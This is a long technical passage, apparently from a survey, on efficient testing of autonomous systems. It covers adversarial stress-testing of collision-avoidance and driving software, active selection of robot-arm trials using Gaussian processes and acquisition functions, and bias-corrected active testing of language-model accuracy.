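The algorithm receives a large reward if the system fails and a penalty for each improbable disturbance. A natural penalty is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. If each probability takes account of what came before, these logarithms add up to the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability. Among runs that end in failure, the most likely one therefore earns the highest total reward. For example, a failure after three disturbances that each have a probability of one in ten earns more than a failure after a single disturbance with a probability of one in 10,000.

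Lee and colleagues applied the method in 2015 to ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them how to avoid it. They searched for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. According to the Stanford AI Lab, the researchers had no access to the simulator's internal state and could influence events only through a pseudorandom seed.

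A seed is a number that determines the sequence of random numbers a program uses. A tester who chooses the seed therefore chooses the disturbances, even without being able to see them. The algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of possible choices, runs each sequence from the start of the encounter, and explores branches with higher rewards more often. It found failures of the collision-avoidance system. A company can also use this method to get an outside test without revealing how its product works.

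Researchers have since used deep reinforcement learning to stress-test driving software, where the possible disturbances are too numerous for a simple tree. Some added a penalty for breaking traffic laws, because the simulated drivers could otherwise cause crashes by driving absurdly. In every version, the tester's model of the disturbances determines what counts as likely. If that model makes sudden braking too rare, the search will avoid crashes that involve it.

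### Using the failures of weaker versions

A near-miss score is of little use for failures that give no warning. For these, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, used the model described earlier, which learns from the failures of weaker versions of the system. Developers already have this data from training. The tester can generate many situations, which takes almost no compute, and run only those the model rates most dangerous.

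Suppose the final system fails once in 100,000 situations overall, but once in 100 of the situations the model rates highest. A random tester would need about 100,000 runs to see a failure, while a tester who used the model to choose situations would need about 100. In simulated driving and the control of a simulated humanoid body, Uesato and colleagues found failures and estimated failure rates several orders of magnitude faster than with random testing, in minutes to hours instead of days. They warned that random testing can miss the failures entirely and lead developers to deploy an unsafe system.

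The method depends on the final system failing in ways that resemble its earlier failures. This is plausible if training mostly makes the same mistakes rarer, but less so if late training introduces a new behavior, such as a shortcut, because the records would contain no examples of it.

### Correcting the predictions during the test

A tester who receives a finished product from another company has no record of its training, so the predictions have to come from a surrogate built on another system, and that system may fail in different cases. Yang and colleagues' method, intelligent resilience testing, corrects the surrogate as test results come in.

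As described earlier, the method mixes ordinary scenarios with ones that the surrogate flags as dangerous. If ε is the share drawn unchanged from ordinary use and P is the fraction of ordinary scenarios that the surrogate flags, the probability of testing scenario s is

q(s) = ε × p(s) + (1 − ε) × p(s)/P if the surrogate flags s

q(s) = ε × p(s) if it does not

When ε is 0.2 and P is 1%, flagged scenarios come up about 80 times as often in testing as in use, and all other scenarios come up one fifth as often.

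When testers can run many tests, the method retrains the surrogate's neural network on the results. When they can run only a few, it combines several existing surrogates and adjusts only how much each one counts, which takes much less data. For example, if three surrogates came from three different driving programs, the results might show that the new program behaves mostly like one of them. When combining surrogates, the training also weights each result by p(s)/q(s) so that the heavy sampling of flagged scenarios does not distort the combination.

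Yang and colleagues tried this on three simulated tasks, none of them involving vehicles. In two, a team of three agents had to catch prey or reach landmarks without colliding, and in the third, a two-legged walker had to cross rough ground. They scored the surrogate by its average precision, which is 1 if it ranks every failure above every success. After 150,000 tests, retraining had raised the score from 0.12 to 0.59 on the landmark task, but only from 0.08 to 0.16 on the prey task and from 0.18 to 0.27 for the walker.

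With 10,000 tests, combining surrogates worked better than retraining in all three tasks, reaching 0.54 on the landmark task compared with 0.21. But one of the three surrogates had been trained on the agent under test, so the experiment shows that the method can identify the right surrogate when it is available, which is easier than testing an unfamiliar product.

The results for the walker show why the method keeps some ordinary scenarios. With ε at zero, the surrogate learned only from scenarios it had selected, and the share it flagged of situations in which the walker would fall dropped from 41% at the start to 4% after 150,000 tests. With half the scenarios drawn from ordinary use, that share ended at 45%.

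Yang and colleagues say that these ordinary draws guarantee complete coverage of the failures, which is true only as the number of tests grows without limit. If the surrogate overlooks a failure that occurs once in a million scenarios, a tester with ε at 0.2 should expect to need five million tests to find it, five times as many as with passive testing.

### Scenarios from generative models

The searches above adjust quantities the tester has already chosen, such as a gap or a speed. Newer methods use generative models to produce the movements of whole groups of vehicles. *Evaluation as Evolution* generates the scene with a diffusion model trained on recorded traffic. As the model turns noise into trajectories, one adjustment steers a few selected vehicles toward a collision with the car under test, while another keeps all the vehicles on the road and their motion physically possible. A small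 language model helps select the vehicles by rejecting those that could not plausibly interact with the car, such as parked ones.

In one set of experiments, 51% of the scenes ended in a collision when the generator used both the force that pushes toward a collision and the force that keeps motion plausible. Without the plausibility force, 88% did, but vehicles left the road more often and their movements matched real traffic less well. Without the collision force, about 4% did. The same car's "collision rate" therefore depends on the generator's settings.

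In its main comparison, the full method caused collisions in 60% of scenes, while the best earlier method caused them in 51%, with much less realistic traffic. The collisions also differed in impact speed, which a count of crashes would not show. Two simple driving programs crashed in about half the scenes, at around 2 meters per second. A third program, which was partly learned, crashed in only a quarter of them, but at nearly 20 meters per second.

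Language models can also write scenarios that target a particular weakness. *SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) first records which parts of the camera image influenced a driving program's decisions, how uncertain the program was, and how abruptly its steering changed. A vision-language model uses this evidence to diagnose the problem, and a language model then writes new scenarios that should provoke it again. For example, if the program detected an oncoming vehicle but hesitated over which way to steer, the new scenarios would require an early and decisive turn. This approach needs access to the program's internals, so it would not work on a black box.

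Do and colleagues retrained four driving programs on the scenarios and measured how often they completed a set of difficult situations safely. Average success rose from 22–37% to 86–93%, compared with 58–70% after training on scenarios from the better of two earlier language-model methods. The test set combined scenarios from all three methods, so each program faced some from the same source as its training. The results are good evidence that the diagnosis helps repair the programs, but not that the retrained programs are safe on ordinary roads.

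Another competition tool, GLLMPro, uses a language model more directly, in place of the search algorithm. It gives the model the requirement and the scores of all previous runs, and asks for up to eight new inputs. It discards any that are invalid or repeated, then runs the rest in the simulator to check whether they cause a failure.

### Crashes with no safe response

A confirmed failure proves that this version of the system broke the requirement in this simulated scenario. The system may have done so without making a mistake, if the crash was unavoidable.

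Other vehicles, rather than the system being tested, often cause the crashes that testers find. Li and colleagues cite a manual review of 192 crashes produced by the tool AV-Fuzzer, which found that other vehicles had caused 151 of them. In another method, the other vehicles started in random positions and drove at constant speed without reacting to anything. This method produced 1,109 crashes, and the other vehicles were at fault in all of them.

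Li and colleagues argue that a fair test must leave the car at least one safe response within its normal abilities. Checking this for an arbitrary scenario is about as hard as designing a driving program, because the tester must work out what a good driver would do. They avoid this problem by using short scenarios in which the car must give way, such as merging onto a main road, changing lanes or crossing at a yield sign. The other vehicles only have to obey the traffic rules, and the car can always wait if it starts far enough back to stop.

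In these scenarios, the tester can calculate exactly when it is safe to go. Suppose the car is stopped 9 meters before the point where it joins a main road, and it accelerates at 2 meters per second squared. It reaches the merge point after 3 seconds, traveling at 6 meters per second. If the speed limit on the main road is 20 meters per second, an approaching vehicle must be at least 60 meters from the merge point when the car starts. The car also needs room to stop behind any stationary vehicle ahead, which takes 2.25 meters if it brakes at 8 meters per second squared. These two distances define the hardest merge the car can make safely. If either distance is shorter, the car should wait.

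The calculation also identifies tests that are too easy. If the car could cross at its current speed without hitting anything, a pass doesn't show that the car noticed the other vehicle.

The eight driving programs that Li and colleagues tested often misjudged when to go. At intersections with yield signs, seven of them failed in 48% to 72% of cases near the boundary between waiting and going, and the eighth could not handle these intersections at all. Reckless simulated drivers did not cause these failures.

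The drawback of this remedy is that it excludes crashes caused by other drivers' mistakes. Li and colleagues say that if another vehicle runs a stop sign and causes a crash, the tester should not count it as a failure of the driving program. A program that never brakes for drivers who break the rules could therefore pass all of these tests, even though real drivers do run stop signs and a good driver can often avoid hitting them.

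### Would a careful driver have crashed?

Other researchers keep rule-breaking vehicles in their tests and ask whether a competent driver would have avoided them. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the tester replays each crash with the other vehicle moving in the same way, but replaces the system under test with a model of a careful driver. The crash counts against the system only if the careful driver avoids it. The standard comes from a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping.

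A generator called CARS produced crashes of which 88.7% counted against the system, compared with 7.3%, 21.1% and 44.8% for three other methods. With two alternative models of the reference driver, the CARS figure was 79.7% and 97.1%. Under all three reference drivers, 73.8% of its crashes counted against the system, and only 2.2% were unavoidable for every one of them.

The reward formula in the main text of Xiao and colleagues' paper has no term for responsibility, although they describe the method as building responsibility into scenario generation. The formula rewards the other vehicle for approaching steadily and colliding, and the replay comes afterwards. The high percentage seems to come mostly from the steady approach, which gives a careful driver time to brake.

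The reference drivers can only slow down along the car's original path, so a crash that a careful driver would have avoided by steering does not count against the car. This may partly explain why the figure fell to 57.5% at roundabouts, where braking is often not enough. The study also left out pedestrians and cyclists.

A human standard can excuse too much in another way. In the cut-in example, suppose the careful driver has the same brakes as the car but takes 0.75 seconds to react instead of 0.5. This driver would crash in every scenario in which the car does, so none of the car's crashes would count as failures. Yet cutting the software's delay to 0.25 seconds could prevent some of them. Comparing the car with a careful driver is a sensible way to assign blame, but developers should still check the excused crashes for any that a better machine could avoid.

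### Why a list of failures gives no rate

Testers can't calculate a failure rate from a list of crashes, even avoidable ones, without the probabilities that importance sampling uses. The cut-in search produced two crashes in 16 runs only because its rule moved toward danger, so two in 16 is not the failure rate. To correct for this, testers would need to know how likely the search was to choose each scenario and how often that scenario occurs in use. Most searches never calculate the first probability, and many have no model of the second.

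Searches also find the same failure repeatedly. Li and colleagues describe a tool, DoppelTest, that generated 330 scenarios, 52 of which ended in crashes. Only four of the crashes were distinct. The other 48 repeated them with changes to objects that should not have affected the car's decision. Fixing four faults might therefore eliminate all 52 crashes, and fixing just one might eliminate most of them or hardly any.

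Testers can still use a search to help measure a failure rate by turning what it finds into a proposal distribution. *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, a short NASA outline by Lipkis and Agogino, suggests doing this with reinforcement learning. The algorithm first learns which disturbances lead to failure, as in adaptive stress testing. The tester then draws random disturbances from a distribution based on what the algorithm learned and weights the results by importance sampling.

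### When the search finds nothing

The competition also shows that an unsuccessful search can be weak evidence that no failure exists. Random sampling found no violation of the speed limit of 120 in ten attempts totaling 15,000 simulations, while CRLFal needed only about 31 simulations to find one.

If n independent random trials produce no violation, the violation rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For the random sampling here, that means fewer than one in 5,000 inputs drawn the same way would break the limit. CRLFal's result is compatible with this bound, because violations can exist and still be that rare. The calculation doesn't apply to the three other tools that found no violation, because their inputs were not independent random draws. Their results show only that those algorithms, with those scores and settings, did not reach a violation.

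Some tools, such as Part-X in the competition report, also try to estimate the probability that violations remain. Part-X divides the possible inputs into regions and fits a statistical model of the score in each. Its guarantee depends on the score changing smoothly within small regions, which is a substantial assumption for a driving program that switches abruptly between waiting and going.

Testers also can't assume that a system which survives the hardest scenarios will survive easier ones. Li and colleagues checked this on their eight driving programs by making a scenario easier after a program had passed it, for example by moving the approaching vehicle farther away. Five of the eight then failed at least one easier version. These included all four programs that used a single learned system from sensors to steering, but only one of the four built from separate modules. For programs that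 fail in this way, even an exhaustive search of the hardest scenarios could miss failures in easier ones.

Random draws mixed into the search avoid this problem because they cover easy and hard scenarios in the proportions in which they occur. If 3,000 of 15,000 tests are drawn from the operational distribution and none of them fails, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. The other 12,000 tests may find much rarer failures, but if they find none, they do not lower that limit.

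## How is the next trial chosen when each one takes time on a real robot?

A computer can search thousands of simulated cut-ins overnight, but a trial on a robot arm needs a person to set out the objects, watch the attempt and score it. Most studies therefore report success rates from a small number of trials, such as 20 to 40, according to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025). These robots still fail often, so failures are easy to find, but their developers lack a map of where the robot does well and badly across different object positions, table heights and camera angles. Such a map would show where the robot needs more training and which set-ups a customer should avoid. With perhaps 100 trials and several hundred possible conditions, the tester has to predict the results for most conditions.

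Active testing for this purpose follows the same loop as Molin and colleagues' test of the emergency brake. After some random trials, the tester fits a surrogate that gives a predicted score and an uncertainty for every untried condition. The tester then runs the condition that the acquisition function rates highest, refits the surrogate, and repeats these steps until the trials run out. Molin and colleagues' acquisition function favored conditions where the surrogate predicted trouble, but a tester who wants a map needs one that favors informative conditions, whether or not the robot is likely to fail in them.

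### Predicting untried conditions

A common surrogate for small amounts of data is the Gaussian process, which assumes that similar conditions produce similar scores. A function called the kernel measures the similarity of two conditions x and x′:

k(x, x′) = σ² × exp(−r²), where r² = Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)² / ℓᵢ²

Here σ² is how much scores vary across the whole map, and the sum runs over the factors, such as position and table height. Each factor has its own length scale ℓᵢ, which the program fits to the results. If table height hardly affects the score, its length scale is long, so a trial at one height helps predict scores at every other height.

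After some trials, the predicted score for a condition x and the variance of that prediction are

mean(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y

variance(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k(x)

The list y holds the scores so far, each minus the overall average. K is a table of the similarity between every pair of tried conditions, k(x) lists the similarity of x to each tried condition, I is the identity matrix, and s² is how much the score varies by chance when the tester repeats a trial.

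With a single trial, the mean is k × y / (σ² + s²) and the variance is σ² − k² / (σ² + s²). Suppose σ² is 4, s² is 1, the length scale for position is 10 centimeters, and the robot scored 3 points above average in the only trial so far:

| Distance from the trial | Predicted score, relative to average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | +2.4 | 0.9 |
| 5 cm | +1.9 | 1.4 |
| 10 cm | +0.9 | 1.9 |
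| 20 cm | 0.0 | 2.0 |

The prediction at the tried position is below the observed 3 points because some of that score may have been luck. The trial gives almost no information about the score at 20 centimeters.

The variance formula does not include the scores y, so if the length scales were fixed, a tester who wanted only to reduce the variance could plan all 100 trials in advance. The test would then be active but not adaptive. Earlier scores affect the choice only because the program refits the length scales as results come in.

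### Four ways to choose the next trial

Four acquisition functions from the literature on active learning give different meanings to "informative":

- Greatest uncertainty (posterior standard deviation) picks the condition whose score the surrogate is least sure of.
- Greatest reduction of overall uncertainty (negative integrated posterior variance) picks the trial that would remove the most variance from the whole map.
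- Information about the model (Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD) picks the trial that would best distinguish between the versions of the surrogate that still fit the data. These versions should each be confident about the outcome but disagree with one another.
- Information about predictions (expected predictive information gain) picks the trial whose result would tell the most about the score in a randomly chosen condition.

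An invented example shows how they can disagree. A robot has 16 untried positions in four groups. The robot's average score is unknown but the same at every position within a group, and results from one group provide no information about another. "Ignorance" is the variance of the tester's estimate of that average, and "chance" is the variance between repeated trials.

| Group | Positions | Ignorance | Chance | Standard deviation of next score | Variance removed from map | Bits about the model | Bits about predictions, summed over map |
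|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of reach | 1 | 1 | 8 | **3.0** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Behind a shelf | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 2.1 | 3.8 | **2.0** | 1.6 |
| Left side | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2.2 | **12.8** | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| Center | 10 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.1 | 8.0 | 1.2 | **7.4** |

Each rule picks a different group. The rule that seeks the greatest uncertainty picks the edge of the robot's reach, where most of the uncertainty is luck that a trial cannot remove. BALD picks the position behind the shelf because one trial would almost settle whether the robot succeeds there, although the result matters for only that position. The other two rules take account of how many positions a trial informs. The one that measures variance picks the left, where a trial removes more variance because the tester's estimates could be further off. The one that measures information picks the center, where a trial provides just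 as much information per position as on the left and covers ten positions instead of four.

The better choice between those last two depends on how the map will be used. Reducing the variance is better for someone who mainly fears large errors. In a Gaussian process with fixed length scales and the same amount of randomness in outcomes everywhere, the first and third rules always choose the same trial. They can choose different trials when the surrogate is a neural network whose uncertainty estimate includes that randomness.

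### The Minnesota experiment

To find out how much these rules save, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, first made complete maps by hand. They used π0, an off-the-shelf model that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Robotics researchers call such a control program a policy. After further training on 120 to 160 demonstrations per task, it controlled an arm in three tasks, which Liao and colleagues graded in half-point steps:

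- picking up a blue block, scored from 0 to 2
- setting a cup upright, from 0 to 3
- taking the lid off a pot and putting a green block inside, from 0 to 6

They varied the object's position on an 11 × 11 grid, the table height (three values) and the camera position (three values). The arm could reach only 86 to 93 of the 121 grid positions, depending on the table height. That left 804 conditions for each of the first two tasks and 723 for the third, where the objects also must not overlap. They ran all 2,331 trials, which at about a minute each comes to 39 hours.

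Liao and colleagues then replayed active testing on a computer. The program repeatedly chose a condition and looked up the score that the robot had already earned there. Each replay started with 30 random trials and ended at 100 trials in total. The researchers compared several combinations of surrogate and acquisition function with choosing all 100 trials at random. They judged each resulting map by its prediction error and its log-likelihood. The prediction error measures how far the predicted scores are from the real ones. The log-likelihood measures how much probability the map gave to the scores that occurred, so it also penalizes a map that is confidently wrong.

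Random testing was a strong baseline, although most active variants matched or beat it. On prediction error, active testing typically reached random testing's best result with 20 to 40 fewer trials, saving 20 to 40 minutes of work. On log-likelihood, it needed 50 to 65 fewer trials. The active results also varied less from one replay to the next, which is useful to a lab that will run the test only once. The best combination overall was BALD with a deep ensemble, here a set of four neural networks trained from different random starting points.

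The larger saving should be interpreted with some caution. Active testing matched random testing's best log-likelihood after only 5 to 20 trials, assuming random testing reached that best at the end of its 100 trials. But the random tests always used a Gaussian process as the surrogate, while some of the active ones used neural networks. When Liao and colleagues kept the acquisition function fixed and changed only the surrogate, the Gaussian process did well on prediction error but not on log-likelihood. Some of the saving therefore probably comes from better surrogates rather than better trials. The choice of trials seems to matter too, because BALD gave the best log-likelihood when all the selection rules used a Gaussian process.

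After 100 trials, a surrogate could accurately predict the policy's average score for camera angles, table heights and positions that were missing from its training. The policy was most sensitive to the object's position, a little less to the camera angle and least to the table height. Liao and colleagues point out that this ranking depends on the size of the changes, and the unfamiliar table height was only an inch from a familiar one.

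The surrogate's map of failures was less useful for deciding where to train. For a smaller set of conditions in the cup task, Liao and colleagues collected new demonstrations where the surrogate confidently predicted low scores. These demonstrations raised the average score by 0.45 points, while demonstrations collected where they had observed failures raised it by 0.61.

### Why the savings are smaller than for driving

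Feng and colleagues reduced the number of simulated drives by factors of hundreds to thousands, while Liao and colleagues saved less than half of the trials needed to reach a given prediction error. The main reason for the difference is that poor results are common with Liao's robot arm, so a random trial nearly always adds something to the map, whereas almost every random drive is wasted when a car crashes once in millions of drives. Even if the goal were only to measure a failure rate to within 20%, a robot that fails half the time would need only 96 random trials, so choosing them more carefully could not save many.

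The goal also differs, because a tester who wants a crash rate can ignore situations where a crash is impossible, while a map has to be right about easy conditions as well as hard ones. The experiment also started with 30 random trials, so active testing could save at most 70 out of 100 trials.

An older study, *An Active Learning Reliability Method for Systems with Partially Defined Performance Functions* (Sadeghi, Mueller and Redford, 2022), used the same kind of surrogate for a different goal, estimating a failure rate, and saved far more runs. It modeled a self-driving car joining a main road at a T-junction, where only the position and speed of one approaching car varied. For each run, the program chose the scenario that the surrogate was most likely to have misclassified as a pass or a fail. It then calculated the failure rate from the finished surrogate. The method needed 81 runs on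 average and correctly estimated the rate at 3.8%. Over five repeats, the estimates had a standard deviation of about 5% of their average, which random sampling would need around 10,000 runs to match. However, the method had to locate only one border between passing and failing, in two dimensions, and the "car" was a deterministic formula.

The study also showed that a single Gaussian process can work poorly when some runs have no score. Sadeghi and colleagues scored each run by how close the cars came, but sometimes their car waited and never joined the road, so there was no distance to measure. Filling the gap with a constant produced a sudden jump in the scores. The Gaussian process fitted the jump with a very short length scale, which meant that each run gave almost no information about similar runs. At the T-junction, its estimate was still too uncertain to stop testing after 150 further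 runs. On a simpler test function, testing stopped far too early, with an estimated failure rate of 1.9% when the true rate was 3.7%. Sadeghi and colleagues fixed this by using one Gaussian process to predict whether a score would exist and another to predict its value. A robot arm that sometimes does not move could cause the same problem.

### Counting the cost of changing the set-up

Some trials can also take longer to set up than others. Moving a block takes seconds, while raising a table or recalibrating a camera may take minutes. This difference could cancel the savings that Liao and colleagues found. A random tester can draw all 100 conditions in advance and sort them, so that the nine combinations of table height and camera require only eight changes. An active tester can sort only the 30 random trials at the start, because each later choice depends on the previous result. If those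 later choices switch combinations as often as random ones do, about eight out of nine will require a change. An active test that finishes after 70 trials would then save 30 minutes but need about 36 extra changes, so it would be slower if each change took more than 50 seconds.

Anwar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection*, build this cost into the acquisition function:

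rating = information gained / (λ × cost of switching + 1)

The tester sets λ according to how much switching matters. With λ at 1, a trial worth 0.6 bits that needs a 5-unit change gets a rating of 0.1. A trial worth 0.2 bits that needs no change gets 0.2, so the tester runs it first.

They wanted to predict how well each of several policies would do on each of many tasks, up to 81 in one dataset. Their surrogate model estimated how similar the tasks were from the wording of their instructions, so that results for picking up an apple would inform predictions for picking up an orange. Like Liao and colleagues, they replayed existing results.

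Active selection often estimated the average scores in less time than random selection. On log-likelihood it was only marginally better, the reverse of the pattern in the Minnesota experiment, so neither pattern looks like a general rule. Choosing a policy and a task together also led to more frequent task changes, and the time these took added up quickly. In the two sets of data from real robots, it was generally better to choose a task and then run every policy on it, as experimenters usually do. Anwar and colleagues also note that their method plans only one trial ahead. A planner that looked further ahead could choose a slow change when ten informative trials afterwards would justify it.

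### Using simulated trials and stopping early

Two other methods reduce the number of physical trials but choose the conditions at random. They answer narrower questions than a map does, but they guarantee a limit on the risk of error.

Badithela and colleagues' method, SureSim, estimates a robot's average score from many simulated trials and a few real ones. The tester recreates each real trial in the simulator and calculates

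estimate = average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the paired trials

If the simulated scores average 0.70 and the robot scored 0.08 lower than the simulator on average in the paired trials, the estimate is 0.62. The correction removes the simulator's bias, however large it is, but the estimate is precise only if the simulator is wrong by a similar amount each time.

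For a policy trained to pick up a tomato and tested on other objects, real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. With 60 real objects and 700 additional simulated ones, the confidence interval shrank from 0.187 to 0.16. Badithela and colleagues calculated that matching this without simulation would have taken more than 25% more real trials. With π0, the correlation was 0.59 and the figure was a little over 20%. In a third experiment the correlation was about −0.05, and simulation didn't help. This fits the formula, because if real and simulated scores vary equally, the differences between them vary less than the real scores only when the correlation is above 0.5. Badithela and colleagues chose the real trials at random, but suggest that future work could concentrate them where the simulator is least accurate.

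Early stopping helps a developer who wants to know whether a new policy is better than an old one. Normally, a tester who checks the results after every trial and stops as soon as they look significant will declare too many false improvements. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, avoid this with a running total of evidence that starts at 1. After each pair of trials, the tester multiplies it by

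1 + ξ × (new policy's score − old policy's score)

where scores run from 0 to 1, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that the program sets from earlier results. If the new policy is no better, the total does not grow on average, so it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The tester can therefore check after every trial and stop at 20 with a 5% risk of a false positive. With ξ at 0.5, eight pairs in which only the new policy succeeds would be enough, because 1.5⁸ is about 26.

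Applied to existing comparisons on five simulated tasks, the method needed 598 trials instead of 2,000. On five tasks with real robots it needed 286 instead of 500, though the result for one of them was inconclusive. Much of the gain came from giving partial credit. A policy that completes 90% of a task before failing is clearly better than one that never moves, but both have a success rate of zero. When the scores recorded only success or failure, the best method needed 1,280 trials on the simulated tasks and 376 on the real ones.

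The guarantee requires independent trials from the same distribution, so the tester can't use a surrogate to pick the conditions. Snyder and colleagues consider active learning not rigorous enough when data are scarce. When there are several policies to rank, *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches by drawing the conditions at random and actively choosing which policy to run next.

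Ranking ten policies means comparing 45 pairs. If the tester divides a 5% risk of error equally among them, the evidence for each pair has to reach 900, instead of the 20 needed for a single comparison. AnyRank gives a larger share of the risk to pairs that should be easy to separate, and passes it on to the harder pairs once the easy ones are settled. The tester can use simulation to predict which pairs are easy. A misleading simulation will waste trials, but it won't increase the risk of a wrong ranking. AnyRank needed up to 50% fewer physical trials than earlier methods with the same guarantee.

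### What the map leaves out

A map covers only the factors that the tester varied. Liao and colleagues kept the lighting, the orientation of the objects and the starting position of the arm constant, so their maps describe the robot in one room under one set of lights. The surrogate's uncertainty doesn't include this limitation, so it can be very low for a position on the table even when the prediction is wrong for the same position in evening light. Adding a factor with three values would triple the number of conditions, from around 800 per task to 2,400, and 100 trials would have to cover them all.

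Liao and colleagues found that testers could roughly predict average scores by studying each additional factor separately and adding up the effects. An unfamiliar camera angle and an unfamiliar table height together lowered scores by about the sum of their separate effects. But averages can hide what happens in individual conditions. Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, tested six policies in simulation with changes to the camera, the lighting, the arm's starting position, the image quality, the accuracy of the movements and the wording of the instruction. They tried 400 starting situations with each change alone and then with all six together, at three levels of severity.

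At the middle level, one policy passed every separate change but failed the combination in 13.5% of the situations. In another 13.75%, it failed at least one separate change but passed the combination. Its success rate was almost exactly what the separate tests implied, but the outcome had changed in more than a quarter of the situations. Another policy failed 13% of the situations when Sawada and Kasahara combined the mildest changes, and in three quarters of those failures it had passed every change separately. This policy acts partly at random, so some of the failures may be due to chance, but it failed only 2.4% of trials with no changes.

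Maps of this kind also reveal little about rare failures. Liao and colleagues ran each condition once because the robot had behaved consistently when they repeated a trial. If the arm drops a block once in 50 attempts at an easy position, the map will most likely show that position as a success.

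## Does the contrast hold for language models and software agents?

A language model can answer thousands of questions in the time a robot arm takes to move a few blocks. Checking the answers is often the slow part, especially in a field such as medicine, where it takes a clinician. Machine-learning researchers therefore use "active testing" to mean one specific method. The tester starts with a fixed pool of questions, chooses which ones an expert should label with the correct answer, and estimates how the model would score on the whole pool. The passive alternative is to choose the questions at random.

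### Why a plain average is biased

Suppose a pool has four questions, and the model gets A wrong and B, C and D right. Its error rate is 25%, but the tester doesn't know this and can label only two answers. A looks the most doubtful based on a surrogate's predictions, so the tester makes it three times as likely to be drawn as each of the others. A is then among the two labeled questions 80% of the time. The plain average of the labels gives an error rate of 50% when A is included and 0% when it isn't, so its expected value is 40%.

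Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, point out that the same distortion occurs whenever testers pick the questions a model is least certain about, because these tend to be harder than average. The distortion is greater for overconfident models, so it can also make comparisons between models unreliable.

Ordinary importance weights don't quite correct this, because the tester never labels the same question twice and each draw changes the chances of the rest. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derived weights that do. Each draw gives an estimate of the total loss among the questions still unlabeled, where the loss is the penalty for an answer, here 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Adding the losses already known turns this into an estimate for the whole pool. Their levelled unbiased risk estimator combines the estimates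 from all the draws:

estimate = (1/M) × Σ vₘ × lossₘ

vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1) × qₘ) − 1]

N is the number of questions in the pool, M is the number the tester labels, and qₘ is the probability with which the tester drew the mth question from those that were left. If every remaining question had the same chance of being drawn, the bracket is zero and every weight is 1. The weights are also all 1 if the tester labels the entire pool.

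In the example, A has a probability of 1/2 on the first draw, which gives it a weight of 1 + 2/3 × (1/2 − 1), or 2/3. If another question comes first, A has a probability of 3/5 on the second draw and a weight of 5/9.

| What happens | Probability | Plain average | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drawn first | 50% | 50% | 33.3% |
| A drawn second | 30% | 50% | 27.8% |
| A not drawn | 20% | 0% | 0% |
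| Average over many tests | | 40% | 25% |

The weighted estimate is right on average, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, compared with 25 for two questions chosen at random. If the surrogate is mistaken and the model gets question B wrong instead, the estimate still averages 25%, but its standard deviation rises to 32 points, so the tester would have done better to choose at random.

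The correction also requires every unlabeled question to have some chance of being drawn. Farquhar and colleagues show that if the tester never draws certain questions, the estimate is too low on average by the sum of those questions' losses divided by the pool size N. In a pool of 1,000, leaving out 20 questions that the model gets wrong would make the estimated error rate two percentage points too low. They suggest drawing questions uniformly some of the time, much as driving testers still include some ordinary scenarios.

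### From image classifiers to language models

The ideal rule would draw each question with probability proportional to its loss, but the tester doesn't know the losses in advance. Kossen and colleagues used the expected loss under a surrogate model instead. In their 2021 experiments on image classifiers, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on simpler datasets, and about half as many on the 100-category CIFAR-100.

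The choice of surrogate mattered a great deal. On a set of clothing pictures with little training data, Kossen and colleagues found that relying on the classifier's own uncertainty was worse than random sampling, presumably because the classifier was often confident when it was wrong. A simpler model of a different kind made a better surrogate. The measure behind BALD, the best rule in the Minnesota robot experiment, did worse than plain uncertainty. BALD avoids questions whose outcome is mostly chance, but those questions still count toward the average score.

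Kossen and colleagues often retrained the surrogate as labels came in, which would take a great deal of computation with a large language model. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, 2025) instead put a few labeled examples in the surrogate's prompt and then left it unchanged. The surrogate could also be much smaller than the model under test. For example, they used the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to choose useful questions for testing the 70-billion-parameter version.

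On four text-classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, active testing with up to 400 labels typically reduced the squared estimation error by 25% to 50% compared with random sampling. The median reduction was 32%, and the largest was about 80%. Under random sampling, squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, so a 32% reduction has about the same effect as labeling 50% more texts at random. This saving is useful, but it is closer to the savings for robot arms than to those for simulated driving, because wrong answers, like dropped blocks, are common.

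In one case, the larger surrogate evaluated the larger model poorly on film reviews, which Berrada and colleagues traced to labeling errors. Of the 45 reviews where the model's answer disagreed most strongly with the label, 75% were mislabeled. A good surrogate predicts that the model will be right about such a review and so rarely selects it, but when it is drawn, it has a large weight and a very large loss. The smaller surrogate did not have this problem in the same setting. Active testing was also less reliable on MMLU, a harder multiple-choice exam, and in the hardest setting it lost its advantage over random sampling. All of these tasks have only a few possible answers, and the Llama models date from 2023.

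For a software agent, running the task may cost more than grading it. Berrada and colleagues tried a version of active testing for this situation, where the correct answers are known and the tester wants to run the model on as few questions as possible. It beat random selection on three of the four tasks and roughly matched it on the other. But the tasks consisted of short classification questions, not jobs that take an agent hours.

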